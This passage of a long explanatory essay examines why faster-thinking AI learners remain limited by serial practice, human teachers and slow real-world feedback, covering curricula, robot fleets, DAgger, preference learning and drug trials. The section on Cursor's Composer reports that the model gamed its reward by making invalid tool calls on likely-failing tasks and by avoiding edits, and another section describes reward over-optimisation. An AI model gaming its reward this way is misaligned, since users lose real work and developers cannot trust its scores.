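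1 − *p<sup>n</sup>* − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For a hard task with *p* = 5%, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Parallel copies can therefore partly replace a curriculum, because they find the rare successes that make a hard task useful. Earlier researchers made at most eight attempts per task, found that the hardest tasks did harm, and left them out. When Pu and colleagues made 32 attempts, leaving those tasks out lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points. When they went back to eight attempts, the rate fell by 16.4 points, though that run also had only a quarter as much practice.

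This can't go on indefinitely. If a beginner succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group needs about 1,600 attempts for an 80% chance of including both successes and failures. At one success in a million, it needs about 1.6 million. Practising something easier first then takes far fewer attempts.

Several recent systems find suitable tasks automatically. *HEAPA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a collection of mathematics problems into a harder and an easier part according to the model's recent scores, and draws most of the practice from around the boundary, which moves as the model improves. The model also writes new problems based on the ones it is practising, and a second model supplies the answers. This method raised average accuracy across seven tests. The model reached the same level with less computation, but in about the same wall-clock time.

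In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed the human-written problems. In their system, Absolute Zero, a model writes small programming puzzles, tries to solve them, and checks its answers by running the code. The reward for writing a puzzle is zero if the model always or never solves it, and otherwise rises as the model's success rate falls. This training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on programming and mathematics tests by about ten points.

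Without a program to check the answers, invented tasks are less reliable. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published the same year, treats the answer the model gives most often as correct. A small model gained 6.5 points in mathematics, but as its problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn of curriculum collapse, in which the parts of a system that set the tasks, solve them and judge the results adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stops improving or gets worse.

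### When mixed training does as well

Experiments on order alone have given much weaker results than experiments on difficulty. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) trained several language models on problems of logical deduction, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning. With the same amount of training, going from easy to hard had no consistent advantage over a random order. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) found that order could considerably change a model's mathematical reasoning, even with the same examples and the same amount of training. The best order was sometimes from hard to easy, and it depended on the model, the complexity of the tasks and how the researchers measured difficulty. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the benefits of ordering as less clear for the first stage of training, in which a model reads each text only once.

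These findings are compatible with prerequisites being important. In imitation, every example includes its answer, so a hard example teaches the learner something even if it comes early. If the learner will see many similar examples later, little is lost when it can't yet understand one. In reinforcement learning, the learner has to find the answer itself, and order matters most when the learner has almost no chance of doing so. If it already succeeds occasionally at every level of difficulty, a random mixture of problems also works.

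Training on a mixture of tasks also tends to produce an order by itself. In the AppWorld run, within about ten steps, no tasks were left at which every attempt failed. Later the model stopped learning from the easy tasks because every attempt succeeded, while attempts at the hardest ones still had mixed results. Its learning moved from easy tasks to hard ones, although it practised all of them in every step. Mixed training saves developers from having to plan a curriculum, but the learner still has to take the steps one after another.

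### Fleets of robots

Robots are the clearest case for parallel experience, since nobody can speed up a physical trial much. *SOP* (2026) describes a system in which robots send their experience to a central computer, which trains one shared policy and sends updates back within seconds or tens of seconds. People take over a robot when it is about to fail, and the policy learns from their corrections. The table shows how long robots restocking grocery shelves took to reach an 80% success rate.

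| Robots | Minutes to 80% | Robot-hours used | Success after 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 2.9 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 4.2 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 92.5% |

Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one and needed about 1.7 times as much experience in total, although *SOP* calls the speedup approximately linear. Part of the loss may come from serial depth, because a robot learns most from corrections to its current mistakes, and new mistakes show up only after it has learned to avoid the old ones. In another of the project's experiments, 80 more hours of recorded human demonstrations raised a policy's success rate from about 57% to 61%, while three hours of practice with corrections instead raised it to 80%.

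The largest recent experiment, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used 96 robots. Its two-armed robots practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which takes two to three minutes. They first learned from human demonstrations and corrections, then improved from their own attempts alone. When a robot fails, the system searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments similar to the seconds before the failure. It then trains the shared policy more often on what the successful robots did in those moments. With 16 robots, this search raised the success rate from 64.2% to 86.7%.

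Each robot practised for the same length of time in every fleet. The starting policy succeeded in 79.2% of attempts. Training with 16 robots raised this to 86.7% and training with 96 raised it to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had taken no part in the training. Training with eight robots made the policy worse, perhaps because they recorded too few different successes to match the failures. A fleet also helps in a way that longer practice on one robot wouldn't, because a policy trained on a single robot can learn behaviour that suits only that robot and its table.

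One training run with the 96 robots lasted just under seven hours, not counting a lunch break. The robots worked about 660 hours in total, which would take one robot nearly four weeks without a pause. Something broke down every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working, and together they lost only 1.3% of their total time to faults.

The experiment also tested how often copies should merge, which Byrnes had thought important. With 16 robots, the policy succeeded in 86.7% of attempts when the robots received a new version every 500 updates, compared with 80.0% for every 1,500 updates and 75.0% for every 100. Waiting too long leaves the robots practising with an outdated policy, while changing it too often may leave too little experience with each version to learn from.

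Larger fleets helped less when the robots depended on human corrections. In the earlier phase, adding robots eventually stopped improving results on two of the five tasks and made them worse on a third. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that the people supervising the robots may have been unable to keep up. In the later phase, people no longer had to steer the robots, but they still had to judge every attempt and put back the phone, charger and box for the next one.

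## Teachers and judges who work at human speed

The people who judged the robots' attempts were doing part of a teacher's job. The idea of teaching a machine this way is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked how to build a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. He estimated that sixty programmers might write the program in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. To save time, he proposed writing a much simpler program that simulates a child's mind, and then educating it.

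Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that this education would take about as much work as a human child's. He noted that computer parts were already about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated the extra speed as a margin of safety in case the machine lost speed in other ways. He did not conclude that the machine would learn a thousand times faster. His plan also requires an experimenter to teach each version of the child machine to find out how well it learns, then change the design and teach the next one.

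### "Algorithmically incompressible"

In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2010) imagines a company that sells such child machines, called digients, as pets. A new digient needs a few subjective months to learn to see, move its limbs and predict how solid objects behave. The company runs it fast, so this takes about a week. Once it is ready for language and social interaction, the staff slow it to real time, because it has to learn these from people. Trainers in America, England and Australia work in shifts, and the digients' equivalent of sleep runs at high speed, so lessons can continue around the clock.

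Many years later Ana, who has raised a digient called Jax, tries to interest a firm that wants superhuman AI, but it turns her down. She concludes that there are no shortcuts to common sense, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible". Her reasoning amounts to a four-step argument.

1. Common sense comes from about twenty years of experience in the world.
2. Nothing shorter than that experience can replace it.
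3. The world, including the people in it, supplies experience at its own pace.
4. A machine therefore needs about twenty years to acquire common sense, however fast it thinks.

In computer science, data are incompressible if no program shorter than the data can produce them. This doesn't limit how fast the data can be read, so even if a recording of twenty years were incompressible, a mind running a thousand times faster could go through it in about a week. The argument therefore needs another premise, that a recording won't do because the experience has to consist of responses to what this particular learner does. The second step is also doubtful if taken literally. People forget nearly all the individual days of their first twenty years and keep their common sense, so they retain much less than they went through. But this doesn't show that they could have acquired common sense from less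 experience.

In the story, researchers run digients at high speed without human company. They copy digients that can read and put them on virtual islands with books and teaching software. The digients keep studying out of habit at first, then stop and gradually lose their skills, and every population goes feral. The researchers then try more varied populations, automatic rewards and hardships. A few of the new populations avoid going feral, but none makes any progress towards advanced technology. The researchers blame the digients' design, but Derek, another owner, blames the lack of people because he believes that complex minds develop only when other minds cultivate them.

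Chiang also describes exceptions. A later type of digient, Sophonce, can learn from teaching software. Most Sophonce digients are too disturbed to be useful, but a tiny fraction will happily study alone for subjective weeks at high speed. These few beat the other types on mathematics tests with much less human attention, but they are very narrow. One wants only to solve puzzles, and another, trained as a personal assistant, won't work for anyone except its original owner. Ana tells the firm that enough digients could form a society that no longer needs people and could run fast, although she doubts it would produce the geniuses she promises. She also recognises that anyone can copy a grown digient, so only the original has to spend the twenty years.

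Chiang's story usefully distinguishes between what a digient can learn from simulated objects in a week and what it has to learn from people over years. It can't show whether real digital minds would go feral, because Chiang chose that outcome. Derek points out that feral children and children in orphanages often fail to thrive, but human brains evolved to grow up among people. In *Raising an AI Teenager*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson quotes Ana's line while arguing that AI needs experience of the world and not just statistical information about it, but the quotation adds no evidence. Language models count against the strict version of the claim, since they have learned to converse and write programs largely from text in which people recorded what they knew.

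### Thirty-nine bits a second

Turing saw that the method of teaching limits how much a pupil can learn in a given time. He wrote that if the teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text and receives a blow for every wrong guess. Each blow, or its absence, supplies at most one bit, which is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to communicate in a language as well.

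Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that speech carries about 39 bits a second. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read 15 short texts aloud. The researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information per syllable. A syllable carries more information when it is harder to predict from the one before it. The languages ranged from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, but people speak the denser ones more slowly, so the rates were nearly equal.

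A listener can use much more than the previous syllable to predict what comes next. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) had a language model predict each word in recorded English conversations from more than half a minute of earlier speech. Measured this way, a word carried about 4 bits on average, and speech about 13 bits a second. The table shows how much a teacher could convey at each rate by talking nonstop.

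| Teaching time | At 39 bits a second | At 13 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 kilobytes | 6 kilobytes |
| 1,000 hours | 18 megabytes | 6 megabytes |
| 10,000 hours (five working years) | 176 megabytes | 59 megabytes |

At the pace of these conversations, five working years of talk come to about 118 million words, or 157 million tokens. That is less than the 200 million tokens the Stanford researchers used to study what to do when text is scarce. Amazon's Ergo, in its fast mode, could generate as many tokens in about 20 hours.

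A pupil who thinks a thousand times faster than the teacher hears one word every five subjective minutes. If an ordinary listener needs the full length of the lesson to take it in, the fast pupil needs a thousandth of that time and spends the other 99.9% waiting. It can use the wait to review old lessons or listen to other teachers.

We can't tell from these figures how long an education has to take, because bits measure how surprising a message is, not how useful. For example, the advice to saw on the waste side of the line takes a few seconds to give and may save ten boards. Apprentices can also learn by watching. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives an estimate of about 10 million bits a second for what the eye sends to the brain, so an apprentice who watches the master receives far more data than one who only listens.

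Researchers disagree about how much of that data reveals the master's skill. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people act at only about 10 bits a second. Their estimate counts only choices that change the result of the task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. For example, it counts which key a typist presses but not how hard. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. In cabinetmaking, the pressure on the chisel does change the result, so a good recording of the master's hands might teach much more per second than the master's words.

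### Recordings and corrections

A fast learner can study recordings of an expert at its own speed, but it has to wait for a human teacher's corrections. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) compared the two ways of learning in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a learner trained on recordings chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. In a task of *T* steps, the chance that it makes a mistake somewhere is up to *T*ε. After that it may be in a situation that isn't in the recordings, and in the worst case it gets all the remaining steps wrong. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the learner's expected total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as about *T*²ε.

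Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows.

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner does the task, and the expert states what the right action would have been at each moment.
3. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier ones and trains again.
4. The learner and the expert repeat the second and third steps.

The learner now gets answers about the situations its own mistakes lead to. If its error rate in those situations is ε, the extra loss is at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a task of 1,000 steps, with one error in 10,000 and *u* = 5, the limit is 0.5, compared with 100 for learning from recordings alone. But if one mistake can ruin the whole task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no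 better than for recordings alone. The proof also assumes that the learner can find a policy with few errors on all the situations collected so far. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to *uT*, so correction also has a serial depth.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. Training on more laps driven by the human expert didn't help, because the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost stopped falling after 5 rounds of one lap each and never fell after 15. A lap contained about 1,000 steering decisions at five a second, so 15 laps took around 50 minutes. A faster computer could shorten the training between laps but not the time the expert needed to label them.

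In the platform game Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's state. A learner that only copied its play often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them. A learner trained with DAgger learned to get free. The program supplied 5,000 answers in each of 20 rounds. A person giving five answers a second would need five and a half hours to supply that many, but a program can answer as fast as its computer allows.

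*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later found that learning from recordings works better than the *T*² result suggests. It analysed learners that maximise the log-probability of the expert's actions, the usual objective in imitation, and counted errors over whole recordings instead of single steps. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a set of Π policies that includes the expert's. A policy that reproduces all of *n* recordings will probably depart from the expert in no more than about (log Π)/*n* of new trials. Each departure adds at most *T* to the loss, so the expected loss is about *T*(log Π)/*n*, which grows only linearly with the length of the task. The paper also proved that interactive correction can't improve on this without further assumptions.

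The kart experiment doesn't contradict them. Its controller computed the steering angle as a weighted sum of pixel values, so it probably couldn't match a person's driving after any number of laps. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied learners of this kind, which can't represent everything the expert does. They found that with live correction, a learner only needs to represent the expert's value function, meaning how good each action is if the expert acts from then on.

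A master may choose between two equally good chisels out of habit. A learner that copies the master has to learn the habit, while one that learns how good each choice is can pick up either chisel. But if it picks the one the master didn't use, it may end up in a situation that no recording shows, where only a live expert can tell it what to do. Viano and colleagues proved that with recordings alone, the number of demonstrations must in the worst case grow with the number of possible situations or with the complexity of the set of expert policies. When an expert can correct the learner, the number of questions it must ask depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, the length of the task and the accuracy required.

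They also tested this on four simple control tasks, with ten demonstrations or ten rounds of correction. DAgger and plain copying both did well when the learner's network was as wide as the expert's, but got worse as the learner's network shrank from 64 units per layer to 2. The new method, OVI, did best at every size and still performed well at the smallest.

Live correction is therefore most valuable to a learner that can't reproduce its teacher's behaviour. A more powerful learner may often manage with recordings, which it can study as fast as it likes. But extra power doesn't help if the recordings leave out what the teacher was responding to. If a master goes by the feel of the chisel, which a film doesn't capture, the learner still has to try a cut and ask the master about it.

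### Nine hundred comparisons

To correct an action, a teacher has to know the right one. Reinforcement learning needs only a judge who can recognise success, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, but it often takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. One person working full time would need about six months to watch a thousand hours of a robot's attempts.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues got round this with a reward model, a network that learns to predict human judgements and then scores behaviour in the humans' place. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. If *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the model's scores for the clips, it predicts that the person will prefer *A* with probability

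e<sup>*r*(*A*)</sup> / (e<sup>*r*(*A*)</sup> + e<sup>*r*(*B*)</sup>).

Training adjusts the scores to make the person's choices as probable as possible. The robot then practises at the simulator's speed to earn high scores, while the person occasionally compares new clips.

The one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so together they contained no more information than about 23 seconds of speech at 39 bits a second. That was enough because the person only had to convey what counts as a backflip. The robot learned how to do one by practising in the simulator, which needed no human attention.

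Better reward models can reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a robot of the same type that learned double backflips from 300 comparisons. Its reward model took earlier moments into account, so it could count rotations. A robot whose reward model scored each moment separately failed to learn the trick.

### Machines as teachers

Developers can also replace much of the human judgement with a language model's. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which people write a short list of principles and a model picks which of two answers follows them better. A reward model is then trained on these choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness, while the model compared them for harmlessness. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested AI feedback on summaries. Human readers preferred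 the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time when the feedback came from an AI, and 73% when it came from people.

A larger model can also correct a smaller one directly. In on-policy distillation, the small model attempts a task, and the large model rates how likely it would have been to write each token. This is close to DAgger with a machine as the expert. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team compared it with reinforcement learning on an eight-billion-parameter model that started at 55.0% on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 processor-hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Another kind of automatic teacher, the process reward model, scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Viano and colleagues think their theory partly explains why both kinds of teacher work.

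When the teacher is a machine, faster hardware speeds up both the corrections and the learner's own thinking, as in a simulation. But distillation can pass on only what the larger model has already learned. A model may be able to improve slightly beyond this by judging its own work, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Its standard for a good answer still comes from people, and where that standard differs from theirs, faster training only makes the model learn the wrong thing sooner.

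### Practising too hard for an imperfect judge

A reward model only approximates the judgement of the people it replaces, and learners exploit its errors just as they exploit a simulator's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the reward model's score lowers the true quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with an artificial set-up. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model played the part of the people. The researchers trained other reward models on its judgements, trained a language model to score well with those, and checked the results against the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the imperfect judge's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

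*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β are constants for the reward model. The distance *d* measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. It returns to its starting level at *d* = e<sup>α/β</sup>, so a learner that goes about 2.7 times as far as the peak loses everything it gained. Larger reward models had a smaller β and nearly the same α, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out. If α/β rises from 3 to 4 with α unchanged, the best distance becomes 2.7 times as large and the best gold score roughly doubles.

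The problem also appears in methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in these methods, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. The formula above fitted these results with about half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction that discouraged long answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

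Over-optimisation limits how far a faster learner can get with a given set of human judgements. Suppose people need a day to compare a new batch of behaviour, and the learner then needs a day of practice to reach peak performance. A learner a thousand times faster gets there in about a minute and a half, which shortens the cycle from two days to just over one. If it kept practising while waiting for the next batch, it would get worse. To improve further, it needs more judgements or a better judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but didn't produce an explicit law for how that number affects the results. A developer would need such a law to calculate how many more judgements a faster learner could use.

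### Learning from live users

One way to get more human judgements is to collect them from people already using the product. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, does this with its programming model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that Cursor introduced to the public in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. It then tests whether the new version has got worse, and releases it to users if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

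Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are small improvements, but the cycle can run several times a day. The company also trains Composer in simulated programming environments, where users are harder to imitate than computers. Some researchers are building models that simulate users, but these introduce errors that Cursor avoids by learning from real users.

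No single teacher could keep up with such a learner, because a person who talked for the whole five hours would produce about 80,000 tokens. Cursor gets a little information from each of many users at once, and it needs large batches because individual reactions are noisy. The short cycle also lets Composer learn from reactions to its current behaviour, as in DAgger, and reduces the risk of over-optimisation.

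A model trained on real users can still learn to game its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. Engineers had to correct the reward in both cases, in the second after the company noticed that the number of edits was falling. Jackson and colleagues argue that users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done, but this helps only if the reward reflects what the users want.

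Users usually react to a suggested edit within an hour. If the five-hour cycle includes that hour, instant computing would make the cycle at most about five times faster. Live feedback is only one source of Composer's progress. Cursor attributes the improvements in a later version, Composer 2.5, to larger-scale training, more complex training environments and new learning methods.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, because users may return only every few hours to check the result. Each reaction should then be more informative, since it will be about a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. A faster model could finish the work sooner, but it would still have to wait for the user.

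## Results that take time to arrive

Cursor's users usually react to an edit within an hour, but a farmer who tries a new variety of wheat has to wait for the harvest. A drug company may have to follow patients for years, and a board of directors may need as long to find out whether its strategy worked. In tasks like these, the wait *e* makes up nearly all of each trial, so thinking faster helps a learner little unless it also needs fewer trials, shortens the wait or finds something to learn from before the trial ends.

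### Bits per hour

A trial that ends simply in success or failure supplies at most one bit. If the learner expects success with probability *p*, the outcome supplies on average

−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits. That is 0.47 bits when the chance of success is 10%, and 0.08 bits when it is 1%. The table gives the best case.

| Length of trial | Most bits per hour | Subjective wait per bit at a thousandfold speed-up |
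|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 17 hours |
| 1 day | 0.042 | 2.7 years |
| 30 days | 0.0014 | 82 years |
| 5 years | 0.00002 | 5,000 years |

The one-minute task can supply 43,200 times as many bits per hour as the one-month task. A search that needs ten tests in a row, like the one for the clamp's pressure, takes ten minutes on the first task and ten months on the second.

A learner can get more than one bit of information from a trial by recording more than whether it succeeded. Weighing a harvest to one part in a thousand can give up to ten bits. A farmer can also plant a thousand plots at once, but neither method gives a result before harvest.

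### Which choice caused the harvest

The learner also has to work out which of its many actions during the trial caused the outcome, a problem called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, 2023) defines it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. Delay makes this harder because many other actions come between a cause and its effect. It is also harder when most actions have little influence, when different sequences of actions can lead to the same result, or when a good result may be luck.

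Suppose a farmer makes 100 two-way choices each season, and each one raises or lowers the harvest by one sack. If the farmer makes every choice by coin toss, the other 99 choices make the harvest vary with a standard deviation of about ten sacks. The better option in any one choice yields on average only two sacks more than the worse one, so the farmer needs about 400 seasons before that difference is twice its standard error. If each choice had its own immediate score, trying each option once would be enough to find the better one.

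More thought helps here, because the same 400 seasons provide evidence about all hundred choices. If the effects add up and nothing else influences the harvest, the farmer can solve for all of them after 101 seasons, though in practice the weather would raise that number. The farmer could also plant 101 plots, each with a different combination, and have the answers after one season. A board of directors can't do the same, because it has only one company to try its strategies on.

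### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

In his essay *Thinkism* (The Technium, late 2008), Kevin Kelly argued that slow experiments would prevent AI from bringing sudden progress. Thinkism is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI solves protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later has the parts for a machine that builds more advanced machines.

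Kelly replies that nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything scientists have written, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Researchers have to get them from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulated cell could run much faster than a real one, but researchers would have to check it against real cells at the real cells' pace. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, perhaps a lot, but denies that it could bring instant discoveries or a quick cure for ageing.

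Ageing research supports Kelly's argument. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so testing whether a drug extends its lifespan takes about that long, however fast the researchers think. Protein folding supports his argument less well. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, which can take months or years for one protein. AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over five decades. Kelly was right that the data had to come first, but they contained far more information than people had extracted from them.

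*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that some discoveries are held up by the lack of an idea rather than a lack of data. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to see a cell, though better glass probably mattered too. The reply also argues that a treatment for ageing might not require a full understanding of cells, if doctors could repair damage faster than it builds up. It also gives an example of how little data a well-prepared mind may need. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. At one bit a month, the portrait would still take 14 years to arrive, and only people who already knew Napoleon's face could recognise him in it.

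### Amodei's five limits

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and the scenario Kelly attacked. Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce, and lists five things that can limit the benefit.

- The speed of the outside world: cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones.
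- Missing data: particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Human constraints: these include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's habits.
- Physical laws: nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects these limits to be strict at first and to loosen as AI finds ways around them, such as testing on cells instead of animals. He imagines millions of AIs working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and guesses they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that they could fit 100 years of progress into one, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time.

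Amodei's estimate of a tenfold speed-up assumes that about one major discovery a year produces more than half of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers would make such discoveries sooner. One of his examples is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists now use to edit genes. He says people had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it.

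Faster thinking could have sped up only part of the work that led to CRISPR gene editing. Researchers noticed repeated pieces of DNA in bacteria in 1987, but didn't know what they were for. In 2005, several groups found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and in 2007 an experiment confirmed that they protect bacteria. Gene editing followed about five years later. A faster mind could have found the match as soon as the sequences were in a database, since that step only required comparing existing data, but not before someone had sequenced the viruses.

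Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. As with the glue, the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug with four times the effect needs a sixteenth as many patients. Better thinking can therefore shorten a trial by producing a better drug.

Amodei uses the Covid vaccines as his example of a fast trial. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer was injected in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months. Amodei counts nine months to approval and suggests that two would have been reasonable. But volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and researchers in the main trial counted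 infections starting two weeks after the second dose. A two-month trial would have left them only about two and a half weeks to count infections.

### Changing the experiment

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a fast thinker doesn't have to run an experiment as first designed. It can run many quick but unreliable tests instead of one slow, reliable one. It can combine several tests and untangle the results afterwards, as the farmer did with the hundred choices. It can prepare for each of its ten best guesses and skip the test. It can also build faster equipment. For example, it could order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory one at a time.

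Plant breeders have sped up some slow experiments. In 2018, Amy Watson and colleagues reported that wheat grown under lamps for 22 hours a day produced up to six generations a year, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse. Kelly's claim that nobody can speed up a living thing's metabolism was therefore too strong. But each generation still took about two months, and breeders still have to grow a variety through real seasons to learn how much it will yield in a dry field. Even bacteria take time to multiply. If they divide every 20 minutes, one cell needs ten hours to become a billion.

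Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of people removing delays. The project was supposed to take 15 years but finished two years early, after mapping most of the genome in its last two years with better methods and equipment. This worked because laboratories could read many stretches of DNA at the same time, and DNA doesn't need time to develop before someone can read it.

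Parallel trials can also shorten the wait for events that happen at random. Moderna's main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, so enough of them caught Covid within months to show whether the vaccine worked. A trial with 3,000 would have needed about ten times as long at the same infection rate. But if a drug prevents dementia only after ten years of use, even a trial with a million patients can't show this in the first year. Yudkowsky and Soares's remedies work best when the delay comes from queues, equipment or too few subjects, and worst when it comes from slow changes in the body.

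### Rewards along the way

A learner can also use signs of progress that appear before the final result. In reinforcement learning, designers often add intermediate rewards, which make credit assignment easier because each reward soon follows the actions that earned it. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

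Andrew Ng and colleagues published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state *z* a score Φ(*z*), such as its closeness to the goal, and the learner receives an extra reward of

γΦ(*z*′) − Φ(*z*)

for moving from state *z* to state *z*′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole trial, everything cancels except the terms for the first and last states. Riding in a circle then gains nothing, and the policy that was best without the extra rewards is still the best. But if the scores are a poor guide to what leads to success, they can slow the learner down.

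### Early indicators

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about, as blood pressure can for strokes. A surrogate saves time only if a treatment that improves it also improves the real outcome.

In the 1980s, American doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. A large trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the risk of death. An AI that searched for drugs by their effect on the heartbeat could have found many more like these, just as a language model trained too long against a reward model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

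Amodei suggests that research on ageing may most need reliable measures of biological age that a drug can't improve without slowing ageing itself. Researchers could then test a drug in months instead of decades. But to confirm that a measure predicts how long people live, they need people whose lifespans they know. Stored blood samples from people who have since died can provide some of this evidence at once. These samples can't show whether a new drug that improves the measure also lengthens life, because none of those people took it.

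### Predicting the end from the middle

Researchers can also check a trial's results before it ends and stop if the answer seems clear, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If two treatments are equally good and a single check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, five checks spaced evenly through the trial have a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and ten have a 19% chance. A fast learner could check after every patient, so it would need a much stricter threshold for each check.

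A learner can train a model to predict final outcomes from early results, but it first needs examples of completed trials. If a company's strategy takes five years to succeed or fail, the newest complete examples began five years ago, and the market may have changed since. The predictions are also least reliable for strategies unlike any in the examples, and those are often the strategies whose outcomes the learner most wants to know.

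### Automated laboratories

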